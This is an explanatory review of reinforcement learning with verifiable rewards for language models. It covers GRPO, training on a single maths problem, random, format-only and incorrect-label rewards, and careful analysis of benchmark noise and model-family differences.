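# Reinforcement learning of language models on a handful of prompts and with spurious rewards

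## What is being trained, and why are the results puzzling?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves language models at tasks whose answers a program can check, especially mathematics. The model writes several answers to a problem, a rule rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Two results from 2025 made it unclear what such training does. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained a small model repeatedly on a single problem. The model's score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) rewarded a related model at random, and its score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

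### From a base model to a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To get a response out of it, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, until an end marker comes up or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) writes as

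$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning this distribution over responses goes by the name of policy, and one response sampled during training is a rollout. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token ("greedy decoding"), and at higher values less probable tokens come up more often. Training needs some variety, because identical responses leave nothing to compare; Wang and colleagues sampled their training rollouts at 0.6.

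A base model is the product of pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It continues the text it is given, so it may or may not answer a question and then stop. Developers usually fine-tune it on curated pairs of prompts and good responses, then apply reinforcement learning. The result is an instruction-tuned (or "instruct") model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this sequence, as well as one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which the team skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The team did this because, they argued, human-written solutions often leave out steps for reflection and checking.

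Wang and colleagues also start from a base model by default. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that a base model has not been trained on the dialogue template that wraps a question in a chat system, so its score before training may understate what it can do. A gain in score may therefore overstate how much training improved the model's ability.

### One prompt, one response, one reward

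The simplest setting in reinforcement learning that fits RLVR is the contextual bandit. A learner sees a context, chooses an action, receives a reward, and the round is over. In RLVR the context is the prompt $x$, the action is the entire response $y$, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the parameters that maximise the average reward over a distribution of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

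$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big].$$

With a reward of 0 or 1, $J$ is simply the model's expected accuracy on prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) states the objective in this form, together with its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises $J$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

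Each sampled response moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, and the reward scales the move. Averaged over the policy's own samples, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is exactly zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. This property is important to the puzzle. It also lets an algorithm subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward for that prompt, to make the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

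*Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) instead treats each token as a separate action and the text so far as the state. Because the reward arrives only at the end and the next state is the old text plus the new token, this description and the bandit one lead to the same objective. The bandit description is more convenient for asking how training on one prompt affects the responses to another. The token description is still needed for the details of the algorithm, which limits changes token by token.

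### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops this network and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to this efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1.

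A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy, which becomes the "old" policy $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ for the rest of the step, produces a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt. Wang and colleagues use 128 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, so 1,024 responses in all; in one-shot RLVR the 128 prompts are copies of one problem. The checker then scores every rollout, and the algorithm converts the scores $r_1, \ldots, r_G$ within each group into advantages:

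$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the six wrong ones gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero, so each rollout with the rarer outcome gets a larger advantage in absolute value. With only one correct rollout in eight, that rollout would get +2.65 and the others −0.38. With seven correct, the one wrong rollout would get −2.65. Every token in a response receives the advantage of the whole response, regardless of how much that token contributed to the answer.

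If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the formula as written divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, while *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong response. Either way, such a group contributes no reward gradient, so the model learns nothing from the reward on a problem it always fails, and it stops learning from the reward once it always solves the problem.

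With the advantages fixed, the algorithm gives every token a score and adjusts the parameters to increase the average score. It averages first over the tokens of each response, then over the $G$ responses in the group, and finally over the prompts. In the form that Wu and colleagues use, the score of token $t$ in response $i$ is

$$L_{i,t}(\theta) = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

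Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in response $i$ under the current policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and the minimum makes the limit apply only where a further change would improve the objective. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token in a correct response from the example above had probability 0.50 under the old policy, its term grows with its probability until the probability reaches 0.60, then stays flat at $1.2 \times 1.73 \approx 2.08$, so there is no incentive to raise the probability further. If the token is in a wrong response, there is no incentive to lower its probability below 0.40.

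At the first update after sampling, the policy still equals the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can matter only when the algorithm makes several updates on the same rollouts. Wang and colleagues' setup makes eight, while the original *DeepSeekMath* run made one.

The last term penalises drift from a reference policy, commonly the model before training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for Wang and colleagues, while *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit the penalty. Wang and colleagues also add an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over more tokens. Neither term depends on the reward, so in their setup the parameters can keep changing even when every advantage is zero.

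### The tests and the models

Four sets of competition problems recur throughout this literature.

- MATH-500 has 500 problems from the test portion of MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems from prealgebra to precalculus.
- AMC 2023 has 40 problems from two American contests for pupils up to grade 12. Wu and colleagues use an AMC set of 83, so AMC scores from different papers are not always comparable.
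- AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest.

Scores on the small test sets are noisy, since each of AIME's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues run AIME and AMC eight times and average the results, which reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers but not the noise from the choice of problems. For a model that would get 15% of AIME problems right in the long run, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. On MATH-500, at 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points. A gain of 20 or 30 points on MATH-500 is therefore far too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but a gain of a few points on AIME means little on its own. Wang and colleagues also report an average over six benchmarks, which adds Minerva Math (272 university-level science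 problems) and 675 problems from OlympiadBench.

The models are small, mostly between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and their weights can be downloaded. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

- Qwen2.5 is a general-purpose family from Alibaba, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.
- Qwen2.5-Math is its mathematical branch. The 1.5-billion version gave the best-known one-problem result and the 7-billion version the best-known random-reward result.
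- Llama 3 is Meta's general-purpose family; the experiments mostly use an 8-billion version of Llama 3.1 and a 3-billion version of Llama 3.2.
- OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the weights.

Results differ between model families. Shao and colleagues report that spurious rewards which help Qwen models often don't help Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

### Why theory would predict failure

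Training on one prompt replaces the average reward over $\mathcal{D}$ with the reward on a single problem, and a high reward on that problem is compatible with almost any performance on others. A policy that prints the memorised answer to the training problem, whatever the question, earns full reward in training and close to nothing on a test. The objective gives it the same value as a policy that solves the training problem because it has become better at mathematics.

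The bandit description makes the gap plainer. *Bellman Policy Optimization* defines the space of policies as a free choice of token distribution at every state. In that space, changing the distribution for one prompt leaves the distribution for every other prompt exactly as it was. Real language models are not like this, since one set of parameters serves all prompts. To a first approximation, a small update of size $\eta$ on response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of some other response $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ by

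$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Training on one problem can therefore help or hurt performance on another, depending on whether their gradients point the same way. Nothing in the theory of RLVR implies that the gradients for correct answers to unrelated problems should align. Also, once the model solves its one training problem every time, the advantages are all zero, so the reward provides no further training signal. Yet Wang and colleagues saw test scores keep rising after that point.

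A random reward looks even less promising. Suppose a coin flip decides each reward. The advantages are then independent of the responses, so the expected contribution of rollout $i$ to an unclipped update is the product $\mathbb{E}[A_i] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)]$. The first factor is zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero and the coin favours no rollout. The second is zero by the same property of the gradient that keeps baselines from biasing the update. Eight fair coin flips all agree in only one group in 128 on average, so nearly every group still moves the parameters. But these moves have no preferred direction, so there is no obvious reason why they should make the model better at mathematics. This argument applies only to unclipped updates, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping.

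Rewarding wrong answers should make a model worse. Swapping the rewards in the worked example raises the mean reward to 0.75 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so each advantage keeps its size but changes sign, becoming −1.73 for the two correct rollouts and +0.58 for the six wrong ones. Before clipping, the expected update is the reverse of the usual one. The arithmetic alone seems to support what Shao and colleagues, in a post accompanying *Spurious Rewards*, describe as the conventional wisdom that effective RLVR needs high-quality supervision.

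### Two readings

The updates may mainly change how the model responds to the training prompts and very similar ones, which would be prompt-specific learning. Alternatively, they may shift the model's disposition, changing a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as how often it works step by step, checks a result, or states a final answer in the expected form.

The difference is easier to pin down if a response comes in one of several styles $z$. Accuracy on a prompt is then

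$$\operatorname{acc}(x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, a_z(x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ is how often the model uses style $z$ on that prompt and $a_z(x)$ is how often the style leads to a correct answer. Prompt-specific learning changes these quantities near the training prompt and leaves them roughly alone elsewhere. A shifted disposition changes the mix of styles, $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, across the board. Take an invented case in which one style is right 40% of the time and another 70%, and the model uses them equally often. Its accuracy is 55%. If training moves the model to the better style nine times in ten, accuracy rises to 67%, although neither style has become any more reliable.

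The two explanations predict different results on unseen prompts. If the learning is prompt-specific, training on one problem should barely change most test scores, any gain should shrink with distance from the training problem (an algebra problem should help with algebra more than with geometry), and adding more distinct problems should help a lot. If training has shifted a disposition, the gain should extend to topics the training problem didn't cover, many different training problems should work about equally well, and responses to unseen prompts should look different as well as being correct more often. The gain should also depend on the model. The same training should leave scores unchanged where the favoured style is no better than the alternatives, and lower them where it is worse.

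A shifted disposition could also explain gains from a reward that carries no information, if something other than the reward determines which style becomes more common. But a higher test score is not enough to establish this explanation. Putting the final answer in a box is also a disposition, and a model that learns to do so can gain many points without solving anything new. A model that saw the test problems in pre-training may be recalling answers. Both readings can also be true of the same run, since a model may memorise its training problem while its habits change on other problems.

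## What does training on a single problem achieve?

Wang and colleagues asked how far the training set for RLVR can shrink before the results get worse. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem worked about as well as training it on 1,209. The importance of this finding depends on how the team picked the problem, which version of the trained model they reported, and whether other problems and models give the same result.

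### How the team chose the problem

The pool of 1,209 problems was a random sample from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems, many of them from competitions. The team first trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps, which is roughly 53 passes through it, and recorded how often the model solved each problem in each pass. If $s_{i,e}$ is the model's accuracy on problem $i$ in pass $e$, the problem's score is the variance

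$$v_i = \operatorname{var}(s_{i,1}, \ldots, s_{i,E}).$$

A problem scores zero if the model always or never solves it, and high if the model goes from rarely solving it to nearly always solving it. The team ranked the pool by this score because earlier work had found that variation in the reward matters for reinforcement learning.

This ranking requires a full training run on all 1,209 problems before the one-problem run can start, so it saves neither data nor computation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present one-shot RLVR as an observation about training, not as a more efficient method.

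The top-ranked problem is about wind pressure on a sail. The pressure $P$ is proportional to the sail's area $A$ times the cube of the wind's velocity $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, which gives $k = 1/256$. The problem asks for the wind velocity that would produce 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The exact answer is $\sqrt[3]{2048} \approx 12.699$, but the dataset lists 12.8.

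The base model could nearly solve this problem. It usually reached the cube root but gave varying values for it. In 128 samples, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% were 12.8. Even if the checker accepts only 12.8, a group of eight rollouts would contain at least one rewarded answer about 40% of the time at that rate. With 128 copies of the problem in each batch, around 50 groups would give the model something to learn from at the first step.

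Training on the problem ranked 13th gave the best result of any single problem. Solving it requires finding the circle through three given points, then the line of a certain form that cuts a chord of length 4 from that circle. The base model reached the right answer, 4/3, in 21.9% of samples.

### The main result

Each run lasted up to 2,000 steps. At 1,024 rollouts per step, the model wrote about two million solutions to the same problem.

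| Training set | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind-pressure problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| All 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

A separate run on the 7,500 training problems of MATH averaged 36.7%, almost the same as the run on two problems.

The way the team chose these scores favors the trained models. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 20 steps, up to 100 per run, and reported the one with the highest average on the same six benchmarks used for evaluation. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the team had only one version of the untrained model to test.

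Checkpoint choice and number format can each change a score by a few points. When the team picked the best checkpoint for MATH-500 alone, the score of the 1,209-problem run rose from 73.6% to 75.2%. The untrained model scores 36.0% as downloaded but 39.6% after the training software has saved it in a more precise number format. These effects are too small to explain a gain of 37 points, but they are as large as the gaps between the trained models, so the exact tie at 73.6% is partly luck. The data support the looser claim that one problem did about as well as 1,209.

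Training on a single problem brought the base model to about the level of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which scores 73.4% on MATH-500 and averages 35.6% before any further training. One-shot RLVR on the wind-pressure problem raised the instruction-tuned model only to 74.6% and 37.1%.

### Does it matter which problem?

Wang and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 14 problems, some ranked high, some in the middle and some low. The table shows some of these runs, each at the checkpoint where it scored highest on MATH-500, with scores for four of the benchmark's seven topics.

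| Training problem | Algebra | Geometry | Number theory | Precalculus | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 33.9 | 36.0 |
| Rank 1 (algebra) | 88.7 | 56.1 | 79.0 | 64.3 | 74.0 |
| Rank 11 (number theory) | 75.8 | 56.1 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| Rank 13 (geometry) | 89.5 | 63.4 | 83.9 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Rank 605 (precalculus) | 84.7 | 58.5 | 82.3 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Rank 1,209 (precalculus) | 86.3 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 |
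| All 1,209 problems | 91.9 | 58.5 | 85.5 | 67.9 | 75.2 |

Training on any one of 12 of the 14 problems, including all those in the table, raised the score in every topic. The other two problems lowered the score in intermediate algebra, and one of them also lowered it in precalculus. Training on a problem from the same topic as the test made little difference. A precalculus problem raised the number theory score to 82.3%, while a number theory problem raised it only to 66.1%. The 500 test problems are split among seven topics, so gaps of a few points between topic scores mean little, but this gap is 16 points. The gains did not shrink with distance from the training problem, as they should have if training had mostly taught the model that kind of problem.

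The variance ranking did not predict much either. Training on the problem with the lowest variance in the pool raised the model's score to 72.2%, higher than training on the problems ranked 2nd, 4th, 7th and 11th. The 12 problems that improved every topic each raised the overall score by at least 28 points. The model almost never produced the listed answer to the other two problems, because one listed answer was wrong and the other problem was too hard. Training on these two still raised the score by 18 and 9 points, and rewards for correct answers can hardly explain those gains. Wang and colleagues trace such gains to the entropy term in the training loss.

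Nearly any problem produces the gain, so it probably owes little to the content of any one of them. The same model reached 65.0% when it was rewarded only for answer format, with no check of correctness. The choice of problem can explain at most the difference between the weaker runs, at about 64%, and the best, at about 74%. Part of that difference reflects how long each run kept improving. The runs on the 11th- and 4th-ranked problems peaked at steps 20 and 80, while the runs on the wind-pressure and circle problems peaked at steps 1,860 and 1,940.

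It is unclear why some problems stay useful for longer than others. When the team reduced the wind-pressure problem to its hardest step, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$", the model reached only 65.4%. They suggest that the full problem, which needs several steps, lets the model vary its reasoning more.

Later work with repeated runs suggests caution about small differences in results between training problems. In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO 58 times on the 7-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math. They ranked 17,186 problems by how strongly each one activated 46 attention heads (components of the network) that seem to matter for reasoning, and trained on the top, middle or bottom tenth. On the larger model, the bottom tenth beat a random tenth by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks, but no selection was clearly better on MATH-500, and a different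 selection worked best on the smaller model.

Results also varied across random seeds for the same condition. In the main comparisons on the larger model, the standard deviation of the MATH-500 score was 1.3 to 3.9 points. Those runs each used about 1,700 problems, and one-problem runs could vary more or less. Wang and colleagues' tables give one score per condition and no spread across runs. A gap of two or three points between two training problems is therefore weak evidence that one is better, though a ten-point gap is harder to attribute to the seed.

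### Science questions, PPO and other models

Scores also improved outside mathematics, on ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams that is split into an easy part and a challenging part. Training on the circle problem raised the score on the easy part from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Both changes are probably real, since the easy part has about 2,380 test questions, which gives a standard error of about one point. The score on the challenging part rose from 30.2% to 33.4%, but this is weaker evidence because guessing among four options gives 25% and the standard error is about 1.3 points.

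The result also holds with PPO, GRPO's predecessor. Training on the wind-pressure problem alone brought the main model to an average of 33.8%, compared with 35.4% for the full pool.

Other models gained less, or gained a smaller share of what the full pool gave them. The table shows averages over six benchmarks after GRPO. The single training problem is always the wind-pressure problem. The last column is the gain from one problem divided by the gain from all 1,209.

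| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

The share is highest for the model the team used to rank the problems. That may be because the ranking suits that model, or because the Qwen2.5-Math base models are unusually easy to improve.

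On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share of the full pool's gain is not very informative, because that gain was only 2.3 points. Training on the wind-pressure and circle problems together scored 21.0%, higher than training on the full pool. Training was also unstable, and almost every run began to lose accuracy before step 200.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model that learned long chains of reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. When trained on one problem, it got worse after about 100 steps, but training on 16 problems brought it to 47.9%, close to the result with the full pool. One problem was also not enough for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but 16 brought it to 21.0%, again close to the full-pool result.

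### Improvement after the training problem is solved

When trained on one problem, the model reached nearly 100% training accuracy before step 100, but its test scores kept rising long after that. The six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind-pressure problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it with the full pool, where test scores levelled off after about 1,000 steps even though training accuracy had not reached its ceiling after 2,000.

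The model's solutions to the wind-pressure problem changed over the run as follows.

1. By step 500 the model solved the problem with a short, conventional derivation.
2. Around step 1,300 its solutions became longer and more varied in style, though still readable and correct.
3. After about step 1,400 they began to fall apart. By step 1,860 the model mixed the correct calculation into long stretches of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several languages.

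At that last stage, the model still answered test problems in normal mathematical prose and scored 74% on MATH-500. On a cubic equation, for example, it tried the rational root theorem, which it had not done at step 1,300. By then it had written more than 1.4 million solutions to its training problem. It had overfitted that one prompt, in the sense that its responses to it had become strange while its responses to other prompts had not.

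The reward stops producing a gradient once every rollout is correct, but an accuracy of "nearly 100%" leaves a few failures. If the model solves the problem 99.5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.995^8 \approx 3.9\%$, so about five of the 128 groups in each batch still produce a reward gradient.

Those few groups have large advantages. A single failure among eight rollouts gets an advantage of about −2.65, whereas each failure in an evenly split group gets −1. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100.

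Failures keep occurring because the entropy term pushes the model to use less likely wordings and methods. Without this term, test scores hardly improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling the training rollouts at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 added another 0.8 points.

The team tentatively attributes the late gains to exploration encouraged by the entropy term, with the known problem acting as a check. Ways of reasoning that fail to solve this problem become less likely, while the others remain. They leave a rigorous test to future work. A rise of 3.4 points is not much larger than the effect of picking a favourable checkpoint, so the idea also needs support from the longer improvement with the circle problem.

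### Is this a case of grokking?

Late improvement on unseen problems resembles grokking, a pattern that earlier researchers found in neural networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. The network first memorises its training data but does badly on test data, then its test accuracy suddenly jumps after many more training steps. Grokking depends strongly on regularization, especially weight decay, which shrinks the network's parameters towards zero.

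If one-shot RLVR worked in the same way, removing weight decay should remove most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on the wind-pressure problem with different parts of the loss switched on. With only the policy loss, which uses the reward, the model scored 71.8% on MATH-500. Adding weight decay gave 71.4%, and then adding the KL penalty gave 70.8%. Adding the entropy term, which completes the usual loss, raised the score to 74.8%. Weight decay and the KL penalty without the policy loss gave 39.0%, about the same as the 39.8% with every term switched off.

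The gain does not come from regularization, and its timing differs from grokking, since test scores rose from the start of training along with training accuracy. However, the entropy term alone, with no reward, reached 63.4%, so the ablation does not show that the model needs a correct reward.

### Later studies of training on one or a few problems

Other groups found similar effects. Wang and colleagues cite concurrent work by Fatemi and colleagues, who got large gains from PPO on four problems. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that filters out groups of answers that are all right or all wrong and clips increases in probability less tightly.

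Training on one problem chosen by reward variance raised the MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 65.2%, about four fifths of the gain from the full training set, which reached 71.0%. Two randomly chosen problems, each used alone, gave 58.7% and 63.0%. One of them did slightly better than the variance-selected problem on AMC and AIME, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the selection method matters little. Wang and colleagues' own test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more favourable to choosing by variance, with the 16 top-ranked problems averaging 42.5% and 16 random ones 40.2%.

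Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not benefit from training on these small sets. Its MATH-500 score was 32.5% before training and between 30.3% and 33.1% afterward, while RLVR on the full training set raised it to 38.6%.

In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one problem for 140 steps and tested it on a wider range of subjects, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, engineering and computer science. Besides problems from MATH, they used synthetic ones that other language models had written to combine several sciences. The most successful problem was to calculate how many photons of a given wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA.

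| Training set | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average of eight subject groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MATH (thousands of problems) | 37.2 | 12.8 | 10.0 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| LIMR (1,389 selected problems) | 38.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| One prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| One geometry problem | 15.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 55.1 | 23.8 |
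| DNA and photon problem | 38.3 | 20.6 | 15.7 | 54.2 | 30.8 |

The single problems match the large sets in mathematics, with one exception, and mostly beat them elsewhere. Li and colleagues attribute this to the range of skills that a good problem requires. But the scores before training suggest that much of the gain could come simply from learning to state an answer clearly. Several of the tests are multiple-choice, and the model's initial score of 5.1% in biology is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the checker could read.

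The geometry problem fits this explanation. Training on it lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5% but raised the biology score to 55.1%, the highest of any training set in the table.

The DNA problem also has a doubtful answer. The molecule has 30 hydrogen bonds, and with the constants given in the problem, breaking them takes the energy of 2.005 photons. The strict minimum is therefore three photons, but the listed answer is 2. Training worked despite the slightly wrong answer, as it did with the wind-pressure problem.

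Few-problem training has also spread to models that process images. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) applies RLVR with as few as one example to questions about satellite images. The reward depends either on whether the answer is correct or on how much the image region the model marks overlaps with the correct one. The paper reports strong generalization across several kinds of satellite-image tasks.

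Wu and colleagues got a different result with logic puzzles. They trained on single puzzles from SynLogic, a synthetic collection with 35 types of puzzle. Training on the full set raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on this collection from 1.5% to 42.6%, but after training on their small sets it scored only between 0.8% and 2.4%. This was partly because neither Qwen nor Llama solved the variance-selected puzzle in any initial rollout, so it gave them almost nothing to learn from.

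The team therefore added two easier puzzles, one that Qwen at first solved in 5 of 16 attempts and one that it solved in 1 of 16. Accuracy on the training puzzle rose within a few dozen steps, as did accuracy on other puzzles of the same type. Accuracy on other types of puzzle did not improve, whereas in Wang and colleagues' runs, training on a single geometry problem had improved performance in algebra and number theory.

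## What happens when the reward is random, wrong or checks only the format?

One-shot RLVR uses a single training problem, but the reward still depends on matching a listed answer. Shao and colleagues kept a large training set and changed the reward instead. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR problems with five different rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose with each one.

Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The headline scores stayed the same. They had left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version, but they now identify it as clipping and warn that gains from random rewards need not reflect improved ability.

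### The five rewards

Each reward is either 1 or 0.

- **Ground truth:** a response earns 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer.
- **Majority vote:** before training, the model answers each problem 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. A response earns 1 if it matches this label, whether or not the label is right.
- **Format:** a response earns 1 if it contains a non-empty `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that puts a box around an answer. Qwen2.5-Math's standard system prompt asks for this box.
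- **Random:** every response earns 1 with probability $\gamma$, whatever it contains. In the main runs $\gamma$ was 0.5, and other values above zero worked too.
- **Incorrect label:** the team kept only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong. A response earns 1 if it matches that wrong answer.

The majority-vote and incorrect-label runs therefore apply the same rule to different problems. The incorrect-label run leaves out the correctly labelled problems, so the problems it trains on are also harder for the model on average.

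The incorrect-label reward is also milder than its name suggests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al.) distinguishes it from an inverted reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one. With the incorrect-label reward, most wrong answers also get 0. If the correct answer is 5 and the incorrect label is the model's most common answer, 7, responses ending in 5 and 9 both get 0.

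### Scores on Qwen2.5-Math

The table shows the MATH-500 scores (%) of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps | Gain after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2 | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.4 | 76.5 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | 73.6 | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Random | 65.0 | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Format | 71.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 |

For comparison, one-shot RLVR with a correct label gained 26.0 points in the same study.

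Most of the improvement came early. Scores rose clearly within the first 50 steps, though more slowly with random rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with every reward, but random rewards took more than 100 steps to help and raised its AMC score by only 4.9 points.

Whether the format reward or the random reward looks better depends on when training stops. After 150 steps the format run was about 6 points ahead of the random run, and after 300 steps it was almost 8 points behind. An 8-point drop on MATH-500 is large compared with the sampling error of about 2 points. It may have happened because any boxed expression satisfies the format reward, so the reward doesn't penalize worse reasoning before the box.

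The top three rewards are harder to rank because the gaps between them could come from the random seed alone. Majority vote finished 2 points behind ground truth and 3 points ahead of incorrect labels. If the 3-point gap is real, it is roughly what the correctly labelled problems added to the majority-vote run.

The differences between rewards are larger on AIME. On AIME 2024, the ground-truth reward raised the score by 15.3 points, while the format, incorrect-label and random rewards each raised it by a little over 10. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the training-data cutoff of every model in the study, the ground-truth reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is between one and two more problems solved out of 30.

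This result is consistent with a small real gain or no gain. But if spurious rewards had made the model generally better at contest mathematics, the results for the two years would probably be more similar. They may differ because the older problems were already in the model's training data.

### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two OLMo 2 models.

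Every reward except the random one, including the incorrect-label reward, clearly improved Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Random rewards were less reliable, and the smaller models in the study were less likely to benefit from them.

The two OLMo 2 models made significant gains only with ground-truth rewards. The one fine-tuned on example responses got worse with the format or incorrect-label reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only from the more informative rewards. When the non-Qwen models improved, they gained much less than the Qwen models.

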